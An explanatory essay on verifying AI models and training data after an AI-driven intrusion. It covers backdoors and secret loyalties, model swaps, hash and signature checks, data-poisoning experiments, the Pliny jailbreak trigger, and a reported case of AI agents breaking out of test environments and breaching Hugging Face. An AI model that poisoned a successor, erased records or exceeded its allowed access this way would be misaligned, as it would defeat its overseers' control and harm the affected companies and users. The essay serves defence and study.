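# Whether machine-learning models and datasets can be trusted after an AI-driven compromise

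## What a compromise puts in doubt, and how ordinary software is checked

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training software sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far each output is from a target, and adjusting the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this until the model can translate, write code or answer questions. Nobody chooses the individual weights or can tell from them what the model will do in a new situation. This makes it hard to vouch for a model after a break-in. A programmer who reads a program's source code line by line has a fair chance of finding an intruder's change, but an altered weight is one number among billions and looks no different from the rest.

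Suppose the intruder was an AI system. For some time it had write access to a company's training machines, finished models, datasets and code, so it could change and delete files as well as read them. The company has discovered the intrusion and wants to rebuild, keeping whatever it safely can because retraining a large model is expensive. But it doesn't know when the intrusion began or what the AI changed. Copies of the AI may still be running on the network, so a file that was sound yesterday may have been changed since.

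Security researchers already consider this possibility worth planning for. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) names four kinds of attacker who might tamper with an advanced model: states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. The paper argues that because AI companies use their own models to write code and hope to automate AI research with them, a misaligned model would have ample opportunity to interfere with its successor's training unless safeguards were in place.

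### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide such attacks by their aim. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or wasteful of computing power. Subversion plants behaviour in the model that serves the attacker.

They expect developers to catch sabotage fairly easily, because performance monitoring and benchmarks (standard tests of ability) will show the loss. Banerjee is a little more cautious in a blog post on the same subject, noting that some damage might appear only in real use and not in benchmark scores, and that a visible drop may not reveal its cause. For people who are rebuilding, though, sabotage is a smaller problem than subversion, because a subverted model can still do its job very well, while a weakened model's owners will eventually stop using it.

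Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three grades of subversion. A model with a systematic ideological bias leans the same way whenever a political subject comes up, so evaluators can detect the bias by prompting it often enough. A backdoor is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input or situation, the trigger, brings it out. For example, a coding model might write sound code except in files that contain one odd variable name. A model with a secret loyalty needs no single trigger. It serves a hidden party across many situations, plans on that party's behalf and adapts to avoid discovery. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term danger, although they judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and agency to carry it out. A hostile AI that shaped its successor to share its goals would have planted a secret loyalty to itself.

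Their report opens with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI coding agents write roughly 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company, use that access to learn how the company filters its training data, and flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent trains on it. The agent then writes subtly flawed code, but only when it detects signs of an American software environment. The flaws, such as errors that appear only when two operations overlap in time, occur at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. The company's researchers take nine months to discover the compromise. Every system updated in the meantime is suspect, and government and industry rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch because they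 can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code.

Banerjee himself doubts the details. A backdoor that fires in every American codebase would fire so often that somebody would quite plausibly have noticed it in testing before release. One triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains the phrase. The scenario is more convincing about the aftermath than about the attack, but even the aftermath is easier for the defenders than it could have been. The attackers changed the model only through public data, so the company can still use its own logs, checkpoints and code to work out what happened. If an AI had been able to write to all of those, the company could not have relied on them.

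### How developers make a model, and where a change could enter

Developers start with a dataset, which for a language model is a very large collection of text, and training code that feeds the text to the model in small batches. A number called the random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The computation runs on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once, often for weeks, and the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights.

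After this first stage, the model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so more stages follow. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a language model with 16 billion weights, gives a typical order: pre-training on the bulk of the text, a "mid-training" stage, an extension to longer documents, and then post-training in three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on worked examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, software scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, engineers convert the weights into a form that runs quickly and copy them to the servers that handle public requests.

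An intruder with write access could step in at any of these points.

| Part of the process | What it contributes | What write access would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Most of what the model knows | Adding or rewriting documents after the filters have run |
| Training code and other tools | The rule that turns data into weight changes | Altering what the model trains on while the stored dataset stays intact |
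| Seed and starting weights | The random starting point and the order of the data | Substituting a starting point of the intruder's choice |
| Checkpoints | Restart points for later training | Replacing one, so that all later stages build on the replacement |
| Post-training examples and scores | Manner, refusals and skill as an assistant | Adding examples that pair a trigger with a behaviour, or changing the scores |
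| Served weights | The copy that answers users | Swapping in different weights after testing is over |

Banerjee and Aarne put data poisoning first among these dangers, meaning that someone adds or alters training examples so that the model acquires behaviour its developer did not intend. They note that outsiders who poison public web pages cannot control whether the poison survives filtering, and that most post-training data is private. An AI already inside the developer's systems faces neither limit, because it could add examples after the last filter and to the private datasets, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect are vetted less carefully.

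Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct edits to the weights, because such edits are easy to notice. If an intruder sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible, and adding random noise raises the model's error well above the values that developers logged at each checkpoint. This reasoning is reasonable against an intruder who can reach only the weights, but it is weaker here because an AI that could write to the model store could perhaps have rewritten the logged values too. Both examples are also crude edits, better suited to sabotage than to subversion. An intruder who wanted to subvert the model would more likely train a poisoned version separately and put it in place of the real one, and Banerjee and Aarne do worry about this "model swap".

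### Comparing a program with its source

Ordinary software has a good answer to a similar problem. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) notes that anyone may inspect the source code of free software, but almost everyone receives the software as a pre-compiled binary. If someone tampered with the binary on its way to the user, inspecting the source code would not reveal it.

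Suppose a user has the source code for a program of a few lines that only prints the sum of 2 and 2, and a binary that supposedly came from it. She compiles the source herself, with the same compiler version and settings, and compares the hashes of the two binaries. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. If the hashes match, the binary came from those few lines, and she can learn everything the program does by reading them. If somebody had added an instruction to the binary she received to copy her passwords, the hashes would differ.

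The check works only if compiling is repeatable. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* page calls a build reproducible if anyone using the same source, environment and instructions can produce a copy identical in every bit. Trivial details can prevent this. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post that works through a historical example, describes two binaries that should have matched but differed in six bytes because each contained the name of the file it came from. Programmers have removed most such differences. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, now checks for them routinely. Its *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages that fail the check can no longer move into the testing version, which becomes the next release. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that over 98 per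 cent of rebuilds for that release succeeded.

The compiler is a well-known weakness in this procedure. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he altered a compiler so that it added a second, secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that change, so he added another that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new compiler. He could then delete both from the source, because the altered binary would put them back whenever it compiled the clean code. A user who recompiled everything with that binary would get the same altered programs. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* repeats the attack with Thompson's own code, which consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script. An unaltered compiler produces a file of 10,724 bytes from the clean source, while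 the altered one produces a file of 12,918 bytes from the same source.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the defence in full. Call the suspect compiler A, its source s, and a second, independent compiler T. First compile s with T. The result has different bits from A, since two compilers translate the same source in different ways, but it should behave as s prescribes, just as two differently compiled versions of the small program both print 4. Then use this result to compile s again. If A is honest and was itself built from s in this way, the outcome must match it exactly. Writing c(s, X) for what compiler X makes of source s, the test in this simplest case is whether

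c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

Wheeler applied this method to GCC, a large industrial compiler, using Intel's compiler as T. At first the files did not match. After a long search, he found that GCC's build script copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it. Once he corrected this, the files matched exactly. The method requires a compiler, a computing environment and a comparison tool that can be trusted at least not to distort the result, and the compiler built from s must give the same output every time. A match proves only that the source and binary correspond, so, as Wheeler states, somebody must still read the source to see whether it is malicious. But they can read source code instead of binaries, which is far easier.

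### Why the check does not carry over to weights

Model weights resemble a binary because a machine can run them but a person cannot read them. However, they have no source code in the usual sense. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists seven things that together determine how a trained model behaves: the training code, the dataset, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, the hardware, and the resulting weights. An outsider who lacks any of the first six cannot rebuild the weights.

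A few developers publish nearly all of this. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release of the entire "model flow", including every stage, checkpoint, datapoint and dependency. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) was released with its training data, its code and the checkpoints from its post-training stages. These releases are about as close to source code as a language model gets. Most commercial developers give outsiders far less. A company rebuilding after a compromise should in principle hold the same materials for its own models, but Hatta points out that even a complete release does not guarantee that a user can reproduce the same weights.

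Part of the reason is that computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 100.8, or 101 after rounding. A GPU splits a long sum into parts that it works on simultaneously, and the order in which it combines them can change from one run to the next. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists this among the sources of variation, along with software that chooses between algorithms automatically. Even a difference in the last digit can matter. The paper cites earlier work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit of a model's starting weights led to a vastly different model at the end of training.

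Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that supposedly identical training runs can produce models with different weaknesses. They took a published language model with one billion weights and pre-trained it twice more with the original code, data and seed, from starting weights identical to the original in every bit. After giving all the models the same safety training, they tested each on about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in a form meant to get past a model's refusals. They then measured how closely any two models matched in which prompts worked. Copies that shared one pre-training run matched almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.984, where 1 would be a complete match. For models trained on the same data with different seeds, the correlation was 0.811. The two reruns matched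 the original, and each other, barely more closely than models with different seeds do.

The experiment covered small models and one kind of behaviour, so its exact figures may not apply to a large commercial system. Even so, retraining a model ordinarily gives a different result, so a mismatch with the original is no evidence of tampering, whereas a mismatch between a rebuilt program and its binary is a reason to investigate. Developers can suppress the variation in training with effort, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of one recent model, DeepSeek-V4, as deterministic from end to end, but this is not yet usual.

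Even if the variation were eliminated and a rerun reproduced the suspect weights to the last bit, the match would not rule out poisoned training data, because a rerun on poisoned data would reproduce the poisoned model. Wheeler's method is useful because it lets people inspect source code, which they can read, instead of binaries. For a model, they would have to inspect the training data, which often contains billions of documents. According to research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, as few as 250 malicious documents have been enough to plant a backdoor.

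### Three separate questions

The question of whether people can trust a model can be divided into three: whether the file is the same as before, whether it was produced the way its makers claim, and whether it behaves well. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A hash shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded the hash. A hash recorded after Thompson installed his doctored compiler would have kept matching, because the file stayed the same. Yet the compiler had not been built from the clean source stored beside it, and it produced a login program that let him log in as any user. A model has the same problem if its first recorded hash dates from after the AI gained access.

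A model's provenance is the record of its data and of what its makers did with it, which is used to check whether the model was made as claimed. A model that was made as claimed can still have a backdoor. Banerjee gives an example that, as far as anyone knows, involved no tampering. The company xAI trained its model Grok 4 on posts from the social network X, which included many jailbreak prompts by a researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. Users found that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove the model's safety guardrails, so xAI's own training process had produced a model with a working backdoor. Conversely, a mismatch between a product and its claimed origin does not necessarily mean malice. A build script caused the first mismatch that Wheeler found in GCC.

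People ultimately want a model to behave well, but they can observe its behaviour only on the inputs they try. In the model swap, an attacker trains a version that behaves normally until it meets a phrase that no tester will think of, and puts it on the servers in place of the real one. Testers who examine the served model find nothing wrong with it, although nobody at the company trained it. Perfect records of the company's training run would not help either, since they describe the model that was replaced. Banerjee's remedy is to check the served weights regularly against a reference hash. This would expose the swap, provided the AI could reach neither the reference nor the program that makes the comparison.

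## Whether the model and data files are unchanged

To check whether a file has changed, its owner needs something from before the intrusion to compare it with. This can be a hash, a digital signature or another copy of the file, as long as the AI could not have altered it too.

### Hashes and manifests

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of one weight changes roughly half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one. The owner computes the hash when the model is finished and stores it away from the model. To check the file later, she computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

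Large models and datasets consist of many files, so developers use a manifest, a list of every file with its hash. If an intruder adds a sentence to one file in a dataset of 10,000, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder also updates the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash changes. The owner therefore has to protect only the manifest's hash, which she can print and keep in a drawer. She should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list, because adding a file doesn't change any existing hashes.

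If the only copy of the hash manifest is stored with the files, an AI with write access can change a file and update the manifest to match. A server under the AI's control could also display the expected hash whatever the file contained, so it is safer to attach the storage to a computer that was never on the affected network and compute the hashes there.

### Signatures

Developers can provide a signed manifest, which lists the hash of each file, so that the thousands of people who may download a model can check it themselves. The developer has two linked keys, a private one that she keeps secret and a public one that she gives to everybody. Her software uses the private key and the manifest to produce a signature. A user's software takes the manifest, the signature and the public key, and confirms that somebody with the private key signed exactly this manifest. It then computes the hash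 of each file and compares it with the one in the manifest. An intruder who alters both the model and the manifest cannot produce a valid signature for the new manifest without the private key.

If the AI copied that key, or controlled the server that signs finished models, it could sign an altered model that would pass every user's check. The owner would have to distrust all signatures made with the key, except those an outside party could show were made before the intrusion. A date inside the signed file wouldn't be enough, because whoever holds the key can write any date.

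Model signing is fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The tool signs and verifies models of any format and size. OpenSSF says it is needed because the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it, so the file has to pass between them. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the tool, NVIDIA is already adopting the standard for its catalogue of models. *From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy conference talk, extended the method to datasets.

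The signer can use an ordinary key pair or a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, an engineer logs in through an existing account, and the service certifies a temporary key for that account and records the signature in a public log. Whoever verifies the model has to name the account they expect it to be signed from, as the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. After a compromise, an attacker has no long-lived key to steal, and the log gives each signature a date that the company's machines cannot rewrite. An AI that had taken over the engineer's account could still sign models in her name, but this would leave a public entry that she could recognise as not her own.

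Verification confirms that a model file is the one somebody signed with the right key or account. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this when it claims that verification confirms a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". If a hostile AI had altered the model before its creators signed it, the signature would still be valid even though the model was not what they intended.

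### Independent copies

If a model has neither a trustworthy hash nor a signature, the owner can ask several other people who may have copies to hash them on their own machines, then compare the results with the hash of her own file. If a university downloaded the model before the intrusion and has kept it on a disconnected drive, a match shows that the owner's file has not changed since the download.

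The age of the copies matters more than their number. Ten copies downloaded after the AI replaced the file will all match, so if nine recent copies differ from one old one, the old one is more likely to be the original. Developers who publish their weights have an advantage because strangers all over the world keep copies that no intruder could reach. A company that keeps its weights secret has only its own backups, so it needs at least one that it made before the intrusion and stored where the AI could not write to it.

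For a dataset, a match shows only that the stored files are unchanged. Altered training software could still have fed the model different data.

### A published hash that matched nothing

Hashes are useful only if people check them. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors in image-recognition models, also examined how people obtained such models. The most popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public web page that then listed 39 models. Each entry typically led to a short description with a link to the weights, usually on another server, and a hash made with SHA-1, an older function.

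For one model, Network in Network, the hash in the description did not match the file people were downloading. The description's history showed that its author had changed the hash once, but the earlier hash didn't match either. Forty-nine users had marked the description as a favourite, and none of the 24 comments below it mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 descriptions had no hash.

Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. They did not think the mismatch came from an attack. But a user who noticed it could not have known whether the author or an intruder had changed the file, because it matched no known hash. The Zoo's download program checked hashes and would have warned its users, but people who downloaded the file by hand could easily skip the check.

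Gu and colleagues also pointed out that the hash gave no protection against someone who could edit the web page, because that person could link to a backdoored model and supply the correct hash for it. They recommended that model collections require digital signatures. Eight years later, *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* still listed a model being swapped for a malicious one among the risks of downloading open models, and considered Sigstore as a remedy.

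### Weights swapped on the servers

A hash check on the archived model does not show which weights are used to answer public requests. Converting a model for serving, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits or dividing the weights among several processors, changes its hashes even if nobody has tampered with it. To detect a model swap, the owner therefore needs a second set of reference hashes, made at the time of conversion, and a reason to trust the conversion software.

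She also has to decide when to check. If the server computes the hash only when it starts, an intruder can replace the weights in memory afterwards. An AI in full control of the server could also show the checking program the genuine file while loading a different one. Regular checks of the weights in memory are better, and they are practical. A model with 16 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 32 gigabytes. A program that processes one gigabyte per second can hash that in about half a minute. A model with a trillion weights would take a little over half an hour, or less if several machines shared the work.

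Finding a checking program that the AI could not have altered is harder. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and an outside computer can verify it without relying on the server's operating system. This method is called remote attestation. The owner must instead trust the processor's manufacturer, and must check that the attested software hashes the weights in use. Members of the public cannot do any of this for a commercial model, because they receive only its answers.

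### The Hugging Face intrusion

The closest real case happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used website for sharing models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed several internal groups of servers, a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its models. It had been testing their hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and they had taken solutions to the exercises from Hugging Face's production database. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face later found that these solutions, in five datasets, were the only customer content the agents accessed.

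Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It said its container images (packaged copies of software, ready to run) and published packages were "verified clean". News reports often merged the two statements. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), for example, said the company hadn't seen evidence of tampering with either the models or the software. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) was more careful, and said the company was still investigating and "has yet to find evidence" of changes to the models and datasets.

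Investigators may find no alterations either because there are none or because their search is poor. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder altered some model. If their search would detect nine out of ten such alterations, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would detect only three out of ten, the chance is still about 7 per cent. To show that a model is unaltered, they would have to compare its files with hashes or copies from before the intrusion, which would reveal any later change.

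Hugging Face did not explain in the disclosure how it had checked the models or the software. It did describe how it reconstructed the attack, by running AI analysis agents based on an open-weight model over a log of more than 17,000 events, some of which were decoys. Such a log is good evidence of the actions it records, but it can support the conclusion that the models were untouched only if it is complete and the analysis would have recognised a change to one. "Verified clean" implies that somebody ran a positive check, perhaps against older hashes, but outsiders can't judge that check without knowing what it was.

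There are other reasons to doubt that the agents altered any public models. According to OpenAI, they were fixed on solving the exercises, and changing somebody else's model would not have helped with that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). This is reassuring about these agents, but it would be much less reassuring about an AI that wanted to subvert the models.

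Hugging Face could not have found tampering simply by comparing the whole site with an old backup, because users constantly upload new versions and most differences would be legitimate. Model owners were better placed to detect it, since they knew which changes they had made and could compare the public files with their own copies.

Later statements have added little on this point. OpenAI said in late July that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the agents had done, but it did not mention any comparison of model files. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later told an audience at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. That does not establish whether they changed any data.

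### Dating the compromise

A matching hash rules out only changes made after somebody recorded it, so the owner has to know when the intrusion began.

Suppose a company saved three checkpoints of one model during a long training run: A on 1 March, B on 1 May and C on 1 July. It began recording hashes outside its own network on 20 April, so it recorded A's hash that day and the hashes of B and C on the days it saved them. It discovers an intrusion on 20 July, disconnects its systems and checks all three files on a clean computer. Every hash matches. The matches support different conclusions depending on when the AI got in.

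| Checkpoint | Saved | Hash recorded | If the AI got in on 1 June | If the AI got in on 15 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 20 April | Unchanged since before the intrusion | The AI could have replaced it before 20 April |
| B | 1 May | 1 May | Unchanged since before the intrusion | The AI could have influenced its training from 15 April |
| C | 1 July | 1 July | The AI could have influenced its training from 1 June | The AI could have influenced its training from 15 April |

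Suppose the investigators first settle on 1 June. The company can go back to B and repeat the training it has done since 1 May, using data and software it has checked separately. It discards C, even though C's hash matches, because the AI could have altered the training data or code in June.

Then the investigators find traces of the AI from 15 April. All the hashes still match, but they can no longer be used to clear any checkpoint. B is now suspect for the same reason as C. The company finished A well before the AI arrived, but the AI could have replaced the file during the five days before the hash was recorded on 20 April, and the hash would then belong to the replacement. An independent copy could still clear A. If a partner had received the checkpoint on 5 March and stored it offline, and the two files matched, the company could restart from A. Even when a model was finished before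 the intrusion, the hash or copy used for comparison also has to date from before it.

Investigators can rarely be sure when the AI arrived. The earliest trace they find proves that it was present by then, but it may have arrived earlier and, if it had write access, deleted the older records. Records kept by outsiders, such as a cloud provider's bills or a network operator's traffic data, are more reliable because the AI probably could not edit them. If doubt remains, the cautious choice is to assume the earliest plausible date, although each month further back adds a month of training to repeat.

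Early coverage of the Hugging Face attack, such as SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, placed it on the weekend of 11 July. By the end of the month, Forlini had reported that it began on 9 July and ended on 13 July. She also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Given the reported start date, a hash recorded in June for a model on Hugging Face's site probably predates the attack.

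OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged there more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. These reports do not prove that the agents could write to OpenAI's model files in May or June. But until somebody rules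 that out, a hash that OpenAI recorded in June cannot show that a file on the systems they reached is unchanged, because the agents may have changed the file before the hash was recorded.

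## Whether training data can be trusted

Hashes and old copies cannot reveal poison that was in a dataset from the start, such as text that an outsider planted on a public website before the company copied it. The company therefore has to judge the contents of the documents, and a large dataset may have a billion of them.

### How a few documents change a model

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by adjusting its weights to make the correct token more likely. Suppose a few hundred training documents contain an odd phrase that is always followed by nonsense. Each of these documents makes the model slightly more likely to produce nonsense after that phrase. Billions of ordinary sentences do little to correct this because they don't contain the phrase. For the same reason, the model still behaves normally when the phrase is absent.

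Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a language model. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each set-up. They then compared each model's perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

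The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The same 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens, against 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models safer.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. Phrases that resembled the trigger did not set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried only similar phrases would not find it.

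They also examined whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor. They planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German, in a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights. The trigger gradually became less reliable over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. How fast it faded depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they declined to draw a rule from only three cases. This is only slightly reassuring for an owner who wants to keep a suspect model and train it further, because she wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't tell when the backdoor had gone.

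### Backdoors that survive post-training

Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through both pre-training and post-training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

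They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker putting it there. They gave the agent each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once.

| Trigger | 4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 4B, after preference optimisation | 4B, after reinforcement learning | 1.7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.6B, after reinforcement learning |
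|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 51.9% | 13.1% |
| Rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The trigger rarely worked before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a test at that point could easily have missed the backdoor. On standard, ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 0.0 per cent of attempts. On the test tasks with the rare characters removed, they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent. Models trained without poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

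The 92.7 per cent figure counts an attack as successful if the agent misbehaves at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. An agent that misbehaves in only 2 per cent of attempts has nearly an even chance of doing so at least once in 32. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once in many uses. The amount of poison also matters. By the paper's figures, 0.1 per cent of the data was about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare characters still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, but that test was run only once and a larger amount of poison had given a lower figure. The two papers together therefore do not show that 250 documents can plant a working attack on an agent. However, needing half a million documents is not a serious obstacle for an AI that can write to the dataset.

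It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that attacks were more successful on larger models, and they expect commercial models to be at least as exposed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that less of the effect survived fine-tuning in larger models. They planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Clean fine-tuning left about 40 per cent of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15 per cent in a model with 709 million weights. The results may differ because fine-tuning on ordinary conversation overwrites a general preference more easily than a reaction to a trigger that never appears in that conversation, but neither group tested this. The models in both studies are much smaller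 than the leading commercial ones.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

These experimenters put the poison into the datasets themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the public web, and Graf and colleagues estimated how often that would work if the attacker posted comments under other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most large text datasets draw on, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. They then inserted text into stored copies of these pages, without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the software that prepares training data. The text survived extraction from the page 71.9 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that got that far passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

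0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which an automated program could manage. Placing the half million documents of the agent experiment would require trying nearly 400 million. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because the crawler doesn't save their text.

There is less evidence that anyone has done this to a real model than people often suggest. The best-known case involves Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak prompts, and accounts of it disagree. Banerjee's blog post describes it as an accident that affected Grok 4. His later report with Aarne describes a successful attack on DeepSeek R1 through text that Pliny placed in public code repositories.

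In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) found that DeepSeek R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny and asked it to free itself as he had freed other models. R1 did this without web access, so they inferred that DeepSeek had trained it on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks. This is plausible, but they did not inspect the training data, and R1 could have learned about Pliny from other pages that discussed him. They call the episode data poisoning but do not claim that he published the collection to corrupt later models.

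The idea that Pliny planned it may come from another incident at about the same time. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said he had "seeded" text on the internet months earlier and used it to jailbreak Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The model found the text with its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher whom The Stack interviewed, classed this as indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches a model while it is in use rather than through its training. This deliberate attack therefore did not involve training data. The other case probably did, but it is not clear that anyone planned it. Grok 4 must be a separate case, because it came out later in 2025.

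Banerjee also looked into the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. He found no good evidence that the articles had changed any model through training. In one preliminary study, 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated the network's disinformation, and the researchers thought this happened mainly because the chatbots' web searches found few better sources on those topics.

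### Searching a billion documents

Suppose a company suspects that 250 of its billion documents are bad. The simplest check is to read a random sample. Each document picked has a probability p = 0.00000025 of being bad, so the chance that a sample of n documents contains none of the bad ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

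n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3.0 / 0.00000025 ≈ 12 million.

Reading the sample at one minute per document would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. The sample would contain three poisoned documents on average, and a reader would have to recognise at least one of them. Even then, the company would have learned only that the dataset is poisoned, and almost all of the poisoned documents would still be in it.

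An older copy on a disconnected drive makes a dataset much easier to check, because a program can compare the two versions and list the documents that differ. A small team can read 40,000 such documents in a few weeks, or restore the old versions instead.

Without an older copy, the company has to rely on filters, which are programs that examine every document. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good documents would miss two or three of the 250 bad documents and flag about 10 million good ones, which the company could do without. That may be good enough, because 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work in the gibberish experiments. A filter that caught only 60 per cent of the 250 would have stopped it.

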